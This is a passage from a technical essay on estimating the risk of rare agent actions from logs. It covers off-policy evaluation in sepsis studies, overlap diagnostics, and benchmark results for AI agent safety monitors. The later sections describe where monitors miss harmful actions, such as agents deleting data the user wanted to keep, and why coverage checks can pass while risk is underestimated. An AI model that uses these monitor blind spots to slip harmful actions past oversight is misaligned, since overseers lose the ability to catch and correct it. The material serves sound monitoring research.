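Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of the researchers behind the AI Clinician, including Komorowski, co-wrote the paper. The team trained a similar system on sepsis patients from the same Boston database, with the same 25 kinds of action, rather than evaluating the AI Clinician itself.

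Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received the treatment that the learned policy recommended at every step, so all the others had a weight of zero. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, although the standard formula would usually give a smaller number. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

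Each type of estimator failed differently. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The direct method gave a steady value of about 70, although with discounting even the survival of every patient would have been worth only about 50. A weighted doubly robust estimate rated the learned policy above the doctors, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that it included some of the model's upward bias. The advantage disappeared when they used a weighted estimator without the model.

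That last estimator rated a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. For this policy, it gave weight only to patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these were mostly the less severely ill. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains that doctors rarely withhold treatment from people in critical condition, so the records of those who died get weights close to zero. Most of the deaths therefore drop out of the estimate, and withholding treatment looks safe because the patients it would endanger most are left out.

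Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument based on matching doses. They plotted the death rate against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given, and found that the rate was lowest where the two doses matched. But they got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses were close to zero, so the curves mainly reflected confounding by indication.

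Their advice was to evaluate only policies that stay close to what doctors already do. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) builds this into policy selection by keeping only candidates that no other candidate beats on both estimated value and effective sample size. A monitor's developers can't do the same, because the agent chooses which actions the monitor has to judge.

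Later medical studies have had the same problem. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, reports effective samples of 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another, and describes these as too few to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty. In the sepsis comparison of *Smart Imitator*, the effective sample was 37,915 for the doctors' behaviour and between 80 and 1,266 for the learned policies. A sample of 1,266 is respectable, so the difficulty varies a good deal with the policy and the method.

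### Can a predictor learn the effect of treatment from these records?

The direct method needs a predictor that has learned how treatments affect patients. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on the records of 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of their illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Models that received the doses predicted hardly better than models that did not. Replacing the true doses with those of other patients barely changed the error.

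A second set of models predicted doctors' doses poorly, so the doctors did not all behave alike. Park and colleagues suggest that the differences in dose were too small to have a measurable effect on the outcome. They also mention that their models may have failed to use the dose information. In either case, an accurate forecast of a patient's condition was not evidence that the model could compare treatments.

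They also summarise a 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues, who suggest that the AI Clinician may favour overrated actions, as planners do. Common treatments have consistently poor recorded results in the most severely ill patients, so a rare and possibly dangerous treatment can rank highest because of an unreliable estimate.

### A language model that recommends sepsis treatment

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to imitate doctors' choices among the 25 actions. At each step, their system draws eight suggestions from this model. It then uses a separate predictor, trained on patients' outcomes, to pick the suggestion with the highest estimated value, favouring those on which the predictor's two internal estimates roughly agree.

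This design limits how far the system can depart from imitating doctors. It also gives an exact probability for every action, so the numerator of each importance weight is known. The researchers still had to estimate the doctors' propensities.

They scored survival as 1 and death as −1, again with a discount, and evaluated several policies on 500 patients whose records they had kept out of training:

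| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Pei and colleagues' system | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Imitation of doctors by a numerical model | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Highest predicted value among all 25 actions | 0.931 | 0.684 | 1.1 |
| Random choice weighted by predicted value | 1.136 | 0.617 | 2.7 |
| Random choice | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

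The doctors' effective sample size is 500, because comparing a policy with itself gives every patient a weight of 1. The new system's effective sample size was 1.9. One patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight, and 47% of the single-step ratios were so extreme that the researchers capped them. Without the cap, the estimate was almost the same, at 0.877.

Pei and colleagues conclude that their selection method improved the estimated value of treatment. Their main evidence is a doubly robust estimate 0.214 higher than the doctors' value, with a 95% interval for the difference from 0.091 to 0.300. The fitted Q estimate also shows an improvement. They regard agreement between the two as more informative than either alone, because the doubly robust estimate is mainly vulnerable to extreme weights and the fitted Q estimate to extrapolation. They caution that the results do not establish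 treatment effects or changes in mortality, and that doctors would need to test the system on new patients before using it.

That caution is justified. The two estimates are not independent, because the doubly robust one adds a correction to the same fitted Q predictions. With an effective sample size of 1.9, that correction depends on very few patients. The interval leaves out the uncertainty from retraining the models. Two estimates in the table lie outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The imitation of doctors should have scored about as well as the doctors, but its doubly robust estimate was negative. If we convert the values into deaths as for the AI Clinician, the new system would have cut mortality from 15% to about 4%, an extraordinary result for a change in two treatments.

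The researchers also applied their language model to 571 patients in a Beijing hospital. There they mixed each policy with the doctors' behaviour until it met a minimum effective sample size. The estimated advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. Better overlap may have removed an illusory advantage. But the mixing also made the policy more like the doctors', and the patients and the set of actions were different, so the comparison does not show why the estimate fell.

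### Simulating an agent instead of reweighting its logs

Sessions of language-model agents are even harder to reweight. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how much more or less likely recorded sessions were under a new agent than under the old one. The ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

Even the propensity of a single action is difficult to calculate. Many different texts can lead to the same command, and the command's propensity is the sum of their probabilities. Software between the model and the environment can also change the command. In one recorded session, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which was not an available command at that point, and the software replaced it with "go to cabinet 1". The old agents also always chose the most probable next piece of text, so strictly speaking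 their other actions had a propensity of zero.

Liu and colleagues avoid weights by running the new agent inside a learned world model called ADWM. The system first turns each recorded observation, such as a web page, into a short list of numbers. It predicts the next observation by starting with random noise and removing it in stages, based on the session so far and the agent's action. A small adapter converts the result into input the new agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats. Another part of the model predicts the reward. The average over 32 simulated sessions is the estimate of the agent's performance.

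The new agent also influences the predictions. At each stage, the method shifts the predicted observation towards observations that would make the agent's later actions more probable. Liu and colleagues intend this to make the simulated sessions fit the new agent. But this is questionable in a monitor, because a command's real result depends on the situation and the command, not on what the agent would probably do next.

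They tested the method in four environments, among them ALFWorld and WebShop. For each agent they made five versions that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random, and measured how well each version really performed. They then compared the real ranking with the estimated one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives the results over six configurations:

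| Estimator | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

ADWM was the only method with a positive correlation in every configuration, but the older estimators were at a severe disadvantage. The direct method, as tested, did not take the new agent's actions into account, and fitted Q evaluation assumed that the agent would take the action with the highest predicted value rather than the one it would actually choose. Some of the positive results for weighted importance sampling came from weights so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

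The test was also easy in one respect, because an agent that acts at random more often nearly always does worse. Under the original protocol, from a 2019 benchmark study by Voloshin and colleagues, fitted Q evaluation scored about 0.9 everywhere because its formula automatically lowered the estimate as the random share rose. Liu and colleagues removed this artefact. But based on their own success rates, the rule "more random actions are worse", which uses no model, would have an average correlation of about 0.93 in the five single-agent configurations, compared with 0.82 for ADWM. In the sixth configuration, which mixed versions of two agents and was a somewhat harder test, ADWM reached 0.81.

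### Ranking agents and judging actions

An estimator can rank agents correctly even when its estimates are wrong. One agent in ALFWorld succeeded in 15.3% of its tasks, but ADWM's estimate was 55.4%. When the same agent acted entirely at random, it never succeeded, but the estimate was still 54.1%. The order is right, which is enough for a company choosing the better version. But a gate compares a predicted risk with a fixed threshold, so errors this large would make its decisions useless.

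A correct ranking also does not show that a world model predicts the results of single actions correctly. Suppose one agent completes 80% of its tasks and another 60%, and each deletes a live table in one of every 1,000 sessions. If a world model gets the result of every deletion wrong, its estimate of each agent's success rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. It still ranks the agents correctly, so a test based on rankings cannot distinguish it from a model that gets every deletion right.

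The usual measures of a model's accuracy may not show how well it predicts untried behaviour. Liu and colleagues compared versions of their world model and found no consistent relation between a version's errors on new recorded data and the accuracy of its estimates for new agents. Testing whether a world model can judge deletions requires comparing its predictions with the results of actual deletions, in situations like those where the agent will propose them.

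## Checking whether the data cover an action

Before a company relies on a predicted risk, it can check whether its log contains enough comparable records. Most of these checks use only the recorded situations and actions, so they require no new deletions. Statisticians developed many of them for medical and economic studies, which usually estimate an average effect over many people. A monitor has to judge one proposed action, so some of the standard remedies work poorly for it.

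### Estimated propensities

One check starts by fitting a classifier that predicts the logged action from the situation. Its output for "delete" in situation s estimates the propensity π₀(a | s). *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011) treats estimates near zero as a warning. If the propensity of deleting a certain kind of live table is 0.0002, 10,000 comparable sessions will contain about two deletions.

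Analysts often check the importance weights instead, but they can miss the worst cases this way. Suppose 1,000 sessions concern invoice tables, and engineers deleted the table in one of them. In an evaluation of the policy "always delete", that record gets a weight of about 1,000, so an analyst can see that the estimate depends on it. If by chance nobody deleted an invoice table, no record gets a large weight, and the analyst sees no sign of a problem. Porter points out that when the number of records of an action drops from a few to none, the variance of an estimate can fall while its bias rises rapidly. A company should therefore estimate propensities for the actions its new agent proposes, as well as for those in the log.

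A low propensity does not show how wrong the final estimate will be. In a chapter based on *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010), Porter describes a simulation method to gauge this error, the *parametric bootstrap*. The analyst first fits models of how situations arise, how people choose actions and what follows. These models define an artificial company in which the true risk is known. The analyst then generates many artificial logs, applies the estimator to each and compares the average result with the known risk, treating a large gap as a warning sign.

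A small gap is weaker evidence, because the artificial company follows the fitted models exactly. If the outcome model wrongly gives deletions a 2% risk, then 2% is also the true risk in the simulation, and a predictor that repeats the mistake passes. Porter therefore calls the method's estimate of bias optimistic.

### Trimming

Many researchers respond to extreme propensities by *trimming*, which means dropping the cases that have them. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, explain why this can help. In a group of N people with propensity e, the variance of the estimated treatment effect is

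σ² / (N × e × (1 − e)),

where σ² is the variance of the outcome. For e = 0.5 this is 4σ²/N, for e = 0.1 it is about 11σ²/N, and for e = 0.001 it is about 1,000σ²/N. Dropping the extreme groups can therefore make an estimate more precise even though fewer records remain. Crump and colleagues derive the best cut-off and show that for many distributions a simple rule comes close to it: keep only cases with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. They repeat the rule in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009).

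Their example is a well-known job-training dataset in which most of the untrained people were very different from the trainees. The best cut-off removes 2,363 of the 2,675 people and, by their calculation, reduces the variance by a factor of 160,000.

Trimming changes the question, because the result describes only the people who remain. Crump and colleagues argue in the 2006 paper that this is still useful if researchers want to know whether a drug harms at least some group of patients. But trimming may leave a monitor with no records. If engineers delete at most 1% of tables in any situation, every propensity for deletion is below the 0.1 cut-off, so the rule discards the whole log. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) notes that this cut-off can remove most of a sample when one group is much larger than the other.

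*Addressing Extreme Propensity Scores via the Overlap Weights* examines a gentler method, which reduces the influence of extreme cases gradually. In the version that Crump and colleagues derive, each case counts in proportion to e × (1 − e). A case with a propensity of 0.001 counts about 1/250 as much as one with a propensity of 0.5, so this method also favours routine choices.

A good argument for trimming is that unusual choices often have unusual reasons. The simulations in *Propensity Score Weighting and Trimming Strategies for Reducing Variance and Bias* (2021) include unrecorded factors that, at extreme propensities, lead doctors to withhold a treatment or give it as a last resort. Similarly, an engineer who deletes a table that almost everyone else would keep probably knows something that isn't in the log. Dropping such records can make an average more accurate, but they may be the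 only records a monitor has for that action.

A monitor can still use the cut-off itself. Crump and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on recorded characteristics, so one can tell whether a particular person belongs to the group the result describes. A monitor could check in the same way whether the data cover a proposed deletion.

### Describing the covered region

A classifier returns a propensity even for situations unlike any in the log. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts a case as covered only if it lies inside the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the records, such as 98%, and every action being compared has a propensity above a set minimum there. For evaluating a new policy, the minimum propensity is required only for the actions that the policy might take.

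Measurements of iris flowers illustrate the first condition. The comparison included two species and left out a third. A method that considered only propensities placed several flowers of the third species in the overlap region, although the data contained no similar flowers.

Their algorithm, OverRule, describes the region in short rules that a person can read. It first mixes the real records with random points and finds a rule that includes nearly all the records but as few random points as possible. It then estimates propensities inside that region and finds a second rule for the parts where they are high enough. For a company's log, the result might be "the table is temporary, or the database is a test copy".

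Oberst and colleagues applied the algorithm to patients who had received high or low doses of opioids after surgery. The rules covered 27% of the patients and agreed well with the propensity model, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy inside the region and the accuracy outside it) of 0.90. This agreement does not show that the propensity model was right. The job training data allowed a stricter test, because a randomised experiment showed where the true overlap lay. On that test, the rules had a balanced accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the propensity model alone. Two surgeons and a medical student found the opioid rules easy to interpret, and such readers may notice an error that they would miss in a histogram of propensities.

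The rules can miss unusual combinations of common features. In the opioid data, the rules for the first condition mainly excluded features that were rare by themselves, such as a certain kind of surgery, and did not pick out common features that never occurred together. A log may contain many deletions and many sessions on live databases but no deletion on a live database. The tests in *AnyGoal* also combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Oberst and colleagues studied how to adjust the rules' settings to find more of these gaps.

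### Distance to the nearest records

Another check measures how far the proposed situation and action are from the most similar records in the log. The software converts the proposed case and each record into lists of numbers, then calculates the distance from the proposed case to, say, the ten nearest records. A large distance means that the log has nothing similar. A density estimate serves the same purpose by measuring how closely the records cluster around the proposed case.

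The check must test the situation and the action together. Finding an unused table is common, so a check on the situation alone would show good coverage even if nobody had ever deleted such a table.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Two deletion commands may differ only in the server name, where one server is a test machine and the other is live. A distance based on the text would be tiny, although the consequences are very different. A harmless change, such as adding a long comment to the code, may produce a large distance. The measure works well only if it gives most weight to the features that affect the outcome, and a company may not know which features those are.

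### More recorded reasons, less overlap

Recording more about each situation should reduce confounding, but it also makes the action easier to predict, which pushes the propensities towards 0 and 1. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a tension between two assumptions that most studies of recorded data need.

Many weak clues can together push the propensity close to zero. Suppose engineers delete half of all old tables, and the log records independent yes-or-no facts about each table. Each fact is true for 60% of the tables they delete and 40% of those they keep. With ten facts, a typical kept table has four that point towards deletion and six that point away. Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the odds of deletion are 1/1.5², and the propensity is about 31%. With 100 facts, a typical kept table has 40 that point towards deletion and 60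 that point away, so the odds are 1/1.5²⁰, and the propensity is about 0.03%.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a general result about *strict overlap*, the condition that

η ≤ π₀(a | s) ≤ 1 − η in every situation, for some fixed η above zero.

Strict overlap limits how much the recorded variables can differ between cases with the action and cases without it. If both groups are equally large and the p recorded variables are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, then

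average difference in means ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

For η = 0.1 this gives:

| Recorded variables | Largest average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

With 10,000 variables, the data would cover deletion only if the tables that engineers delete were almost identical on average to those they keep. That is unlikely if engineers choose with any care.

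D'Amour and colleagues also show that under strict overlap no classifier can predict the action with an accuracy above 1 − η. This gives a quick test. If a classifier is right about 97% of new records, strict overlap with η = 0.1 cannot hold. A related formula limits what trimming can save:

share of cases kept ≤ (1 − accuracy of the best possible classifier) / η.

If engineers delete one table in 1,000, a model that always predicts "keep" is 99.9% accurate. The propensity, or probability of deletion given the circumstances, averages 0.001 across the log, so at most 0.001/0.1 = 1% of cases can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

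Coverage is less of a problem if the variables are strongly correlated, because a thousand versions of the same fact add little information, or if only a few variables influence the choice. The second condition may hold in many agent sessions, where most of the stored text has nothing to do with a decision such as whether to delete a table.

Recording more details can also reveal a gap that was already in the data. Suppose half of the old tables have a backup, and engineers delete 90% of those and none of the others. If the log doesn't record which tables have backups, the propensity of deletion appears to be 45% for every table. Overlap looks excellent, and the estimated risk is zero. Once the log includes backups, the propensity is 90% for tables with a backup and 0% for tables without one. Nobody has ever deleted a table without a backup, so the company never had any data on what happens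 when someone does.

Some variables reduce overlap for no benefit. If one engineer deletes tables more readily than another, the name of the person on duty helps to predict deletions, but correcting for it removes no bias if it has no other connection with harm. D'Amour and colleagues cite advice to leave such variables out. They also describe a weaker condition that can be enough, which is overlap in a summary of the variables that predict the outcome. In the earlier example, where harm depended on only two facts about a table, the log would need to cover only the four combinations of those facts. But the company must know that these are the right facts, and it may not be able to learn that from the log.

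### Warning signals inside a world model

A world model's behaviour may also show where it lacks data. To study this, Hansen and Wang assembled 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks. The recordings include random actions, skilled play with added mistakes, and human play. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and set the other ten aside.

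The model compresses each picture into a list of numbers, predicts the next list from the current one and the action, and turns the result back into a picture. Hansen and Wang distinguish three types of failure:

- In *perceptual* failures, the model misrepresents the scene before it has predicted anything.
- In *action-marginalized* failures, the prediction hardly depends on the action.
- In *scene-diverging* failures, a series of predictions drifts into implausible events.

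They detect the second type with the shuffling test described earlier. If the error with shuffled actions is less than 1.1 times the original error, they count the actions as ignored.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that can be calculated while the model runs. The first converts a predicted state into a picture and back, and measures how much the state changes. The model refines each prediction in several steps, and the second signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later steps. The third repeats the prediction from different random starting points and measures the spread of the results. Since busy scenes raise all three signals, they divide each by the usual amount of motion.

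They checked the signals on about 9,000 new sequences from the 200 training tasks. Prediction quality was the improvement over simply repeating the last picture. The rank correlation between each signal and this quality was about −0.80, so higher signals went with worse predictions. The table shows how well different measures identified failures, using the AUROC (0.5 is no better than chance):

| Measure | Actions ignored | No better than repeating the last picture |
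|---|---|---|
| Change after conversion to a picture and back | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Movement between refinement steps | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Spread across random starting points | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest records | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Amount of motion | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Number of recorded frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The three signals did better than the distance to the nearest records, and the number of frames was almost useless, so a large log can evidently still have poor coverage. But the amount of motion alone did about as well as the signals in the last column. In a nearly still scene, it is hard to predict better than by repeating the last picture, and dividing by a small amount of motion makes the signals large. Part of the correlation of 0.80 may therefore reflect how still the scenes were.

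Hansen and Wang also changed the training data, which gives stronger evidence that coverage matters. In further training, they gave every task equal weight instead of favouring tasks with long recordings. The shuffling ratio rose by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.02 when the part of the model that predicts the next state kept the usual sampling. On the ten new tasks, adding 50 recordings per task raised the planning score from 0.28 to 0.33 when the first signal guided the collection, but lowered it to 0.23 when the actions were random. These scores come from only three attempts per task.

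Hansen and Wang tested one fairly small model on simulated tasks, and they caution that the results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots with noisy sensors and hidden information. The correlation also combines sequences from 200 tasks, so it may largely reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. But a monitor has to detect whether its prediction for a deletion is less reliable than its prediction for a routine command in the same session.

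### A good effective sample size with poor coverage

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that a high effective sample size can be misleading. They compared five language-model setups on 4,961 user requests, partly by reweighting one setup's recorded answers to estimate the quality of the others. With the raw weights, the effective sample size was less than 1% of the number of recorded answers. Evening out the weights raised this to over 80%, but the estimates ranked pairs of setups correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing.

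Capping the weights is a simpler procedure that shows how this can happen. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the ten deletions each had a weight of 50, and the effective sample size was about 40. If the company caps all weights at 2, the effective sample size rises to about 924, even though the log still contains only ten deletions. Their share of the total weight drops from 50% to 4%.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a different check, *target-typicality coverage*. They count an answer as typical of the new setup if the setup gives its words a high average probability, with the cutoff set so that 90% of the setup's own answers qualify. Coverage is the share of logged answers that also qualify. For setups that differed meaningfully from the logged one, coverage was between 19% and 49%. They recommend against relying on logs alone if it is below 70%.

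They also derive a lower limit on the error. Suppose the new policy spends a share α of its time in some region, and the log spends a share β there. If the proportions within the region match, then

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(β × n),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome in the region and n is the number of records. For the agent that deletes half of the tables, α is 0.5, β is 0.01 and n is 1,000. If half of the deletions do harm, σ is 0.5 and the standard error is at least 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Evening out the weights adds no information about deletions.

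Poor coverage probably explains only part of the failure. By this formula, coverage of 19% to 49% would raise the minimum error only by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, but Landesberg and Narayan report factors of 24 to 61. Most of the increase presumably came from mismatches within the typical region. The probabilities behind the weights were also unreliable. Even for a copy of the logged setup, where every weight should have been 1, the raw effective sample was only 26%.

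Their check can also miss rare actions, because it leaves out the least typical 10% of the new setup's answers. An action that an agent takes once in 1,000 sessions may well be among them.

### Models that agree and are wrong

Developers can also train several predictors, called an *ensemble*, on the same log, each from a different random starting point, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of poor coverage. If one predictor gives a deletion a 1% risk and another gives it 70%, the log does not contain enough information to determine the risk.

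Agreement is less informative. The average squared error of the members has two parts:

average squared error = variance among the members + (average prediction − truth)².

Disagreement measures only how much the models' predictions vary, not how far their average is from the true risk. Suppose five models predict that the risk of deleting the invoice table is 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%, while the true risk is 60%. The predictions differ by at most two percentage points, but their average is 58 points too low.

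The models are likely to share errors because they have much in common. If nearly all logged commands were harmless, each model may learn to predict "harmless" for anything unfamiliar. Training each model on a different random sample of the log does not help if the log contains no deletions, because none of the samples will contain any. Hansen and Wang's third signal has even less variety, since all its predictions come from a single trained model.

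### Confounded records pass every check

A log can cover an action well and still lead to a wrong risk estimate. Suppose engineers considered 2,000 similar old tables and deleted 1,000 of them. As in the earlier example, they usually checked for a backup first, but the log doesn't record that check.

Every coverage check gives a good result. The propensity of deletion is 50%, so trimming removes nothing. The log contains many records almost identical to the proposed action. For the policy "always delete", all 1,000 deletions have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000. The models in an ensemble will all predict a risk of about 3%, but the risk is 60% for an agent that never checks for backups.

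The checks cannot detect this error because they use only logged data. Porter says that the parametric bootstrap does not address unrecorded confounding.

Detecting the error requires either a record of the missing reason or outcomes from the new agent. Landesberg and Narayan use the second approach to check an automatic judge that predicts the quality of answers. They collect a small sample of trusted scores for each new setup and compare the sample's average with the average prediction. The check detected that the true scores for one deliberately unhelpful setup were 0.31 lower than predicted.

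Because deletions are rare, even a large error on them would hardly change the average error over all actions. The company would have to check deletions separately, which requires knowing how some of the agent's own deletions turned out.

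## How monitors of AI agents perform on rare harmful actions

Most companies have few deletions with known outcomes, so researchers test monitors on harmful actions they collect or invent, usually in simulated environments, and count how many a monitor catches. The share it catches is its *recall*, and the share it misses is its *miss rate*.

Many monitors have low recall in these tests, but that alone does not prove they share the weakness of a predictor fitted to logs. A monitor may also miss a harmful action because its input left out a relevant fact, it was wrong about what the user had allowed, or its threshold was too high. More records of rare actions would not correct these mistakes. Comparisons between models that differ mainly in their training data are therefore more informative than recall alone.

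### Where monitors get their knowledge

*SafePred* uses a general language model as its world model. A language model first turns a set of safety documents into a list of rules. Before each action, the world model receives the task, a text description of the screen, the proposed action, up to seven recent steps, the agent's plan and the rules. It describes in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can remove. It then lists the rules these results would break, and a fixed formula converts this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and plan.

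A monitor of this kind doesn't depend on a company's logs, but it can only use facts in its input or training text. The developers also trained a smaller version on 1,417 examples in which larger models predicted the consequences of actions. This version was trained to match those predictions rather than observed results, so it can learn the larger models' mistakes.

In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to monitor agents that operate phone apps. The monitor first screens the user's request. Before each action, it uses a screenshot and the proposed action to predict the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. The researchers write that they could not collect risky phone operations at scale for technical, ethical and legal reasons. They trained the model on 148,000 examples, including recorded screen changes and 59,000 general safety questions that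 involve no phone screen. They collected a small number of risky operations by hand, and a language model wrote ten safe and ten unsafe examples for each of 100 apps.

Monitors can learn the wrong lesson from invented examples. Yu and colleagues describe one in which a user asks an agent to buy a white T-shirt and the agent clicks the checkout button. The click is labelled "unsafe" as an unauthorised payment, even though the user had asked for the purchase.

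In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller network that updates a numerical summary of the session at every step. They first trained the network to predict a numerical version of the next observation, then to estimate the risk that the proposed action does immediate harm and the risk that the session is heading towards harm. For the second risk, the training label is 1 for the step just before a harmful one, and about 0.51 and 0.26 for the two steps before that. The monitor combines the estimates and compares them with thresholds based on safe sessions. All the training sessions came from one benchmark, SafetyDrift. Of the monitors described here, DreamGuard is the most similar to a consequence predictor fitted to logs.

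*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guard model that reads a whole session and labels it safe or unsafe. Its developers generated more than 100,000 training sessions. For each one, a program picked one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 types of failure and one of 10 types of harm. Language models then wrote a user request, agent actions and tool responses to fit those categories. This method can produce as many examples of a rare harm as the developers want. But the consequences in these sessions are ones that a language model predicted, so its errors about how a tool works can end up in the training data.

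Other monitors estimate the probability of a future violation from a small set of states that people define by hand. Lin and colleagues give the example of ProbGuard, first published as Pro2Guard. If such a model counts how often one state followed another in recorded sessions, it has no count for a step that never occurred in them. It also can't distinguish a table that has a backup from one that doesn't, unless someone included backups in the definition of the states.

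### How much general models already know

A strong objection to the argument from sparse logs is that general language models are trained on accounts of far more disasters than any company has recorded, so their training data may include actions missing from the logs.

The tests in *AgentDoG* support this objection. The table shows the share of unsafe sessions that each model caught on three benchmarks:

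| Model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 74.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4% | 33.1% | 52.8% |
| AgentDoG, based on Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 77.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.4% | 24.7% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.2, a general model that was not trained on AgentDoG's data, caught about as many unsafe sessions as AgentDoG. But it raised more false alarms on ATBench, where the published figures imply that it flagged about 18% of the safe sessions, compared with 10% for AgentDoG.

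ATBench favours general models in two ways. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the four models whose votes helped set the correct labels, although people reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. The reviewers also checked that observable evidence supported each "unsafe" label. A session that was dangerous only because of a fact missing from the text would probably fail this check, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can recognise harm visible in the session.

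*SafePred* also reports good results for a general model, tested with a GPT-4o agent on the OS-Harm benchmark. The agent followed the safety rules in 87% of tasks without a monitor and in 99% with SafePred. The system was designed mainly for delayed risks, but only 44 of the tasks involved them. The percentages reported for those tasks imply that the agent broke a rule in 3 of them without the monitor and in none with it. Adding general safety advice to the agent's instructions also eliminated these violations, but the agent then completed hardly any of the 44 tasks.

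SafePred did much worse when Lin and colleagues tested it on four other benchmarks, catching between 15% and 38% of unsafe sessions. They were comparing it with their own competing system, and their tests used a different format from the computer tasks SafePred was built for. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a monitor's success on one benchmark is a poor guide to its general ability.

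### When the danger depends on the situation

*OSGuard* tests harms that depend on the details of a situation. It turns 40 ordinary computer tasks that its agent could already complete into 45 tasks with a hidden hazard. The instructions stay the same, and a safe solution remains possible. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history. *OSGuard* adds entries from other websites to the browser's history, so an agent that clears everything completes the task but destroys data the user wanted to keep.

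The first test of the monitors used 324 single actions, which people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best monitor, the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 69% of the unsafe actions as unsafe. The gate may have blocked some of the other unsafe actions too, because it also stops actions that the monitor labels "unrelated".

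Accuracy varied greatly with the source of the action. The monitor was right about every action from ordinary sessions and about 84% of those from a language model instructed to propose something unsafe. On actions from the tasks with traps, it was right only half the time. This last figure comes from 58 actions, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

In the full tasks, the monitor made almost no difference. Without it, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the system stopped the other two after repeated blocks. The monitor turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that would have been safe.

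These results show that harms of this kind are hard to recognise even for a model with broad knowledge, which weakens the objection that general knowledge can replace records. A general model surely has enough knowledge to predict that clearing an entire browser history deletes more than the YouTube entries, but it still has to identify which entries are present and infer that the user wants to keep them. The results don't show a problem with logs, because nobody had trained this monitor on a log of past actions.

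### Models that differ in their training data

Yu and colleagues' tests include a closer comparison. They started with a general model, Qwen3-VL, that can read screenshots. They compared it with MobileWorld, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to predict how phone screens change, and with their own version, which had safety examples as well. Each model answered questions about the next screen and judged 204 recorded sessions, half of them unsafe. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages:

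| Model | Correct answers about the next screen | Unsafe sessions caught, of 102 | Safe sessions flagged, of 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 65 | 28 |
| MobileWorld | 71.4% | 52 | 21 |
| SeerGuard's model | 76.2% | 81 | 41 |

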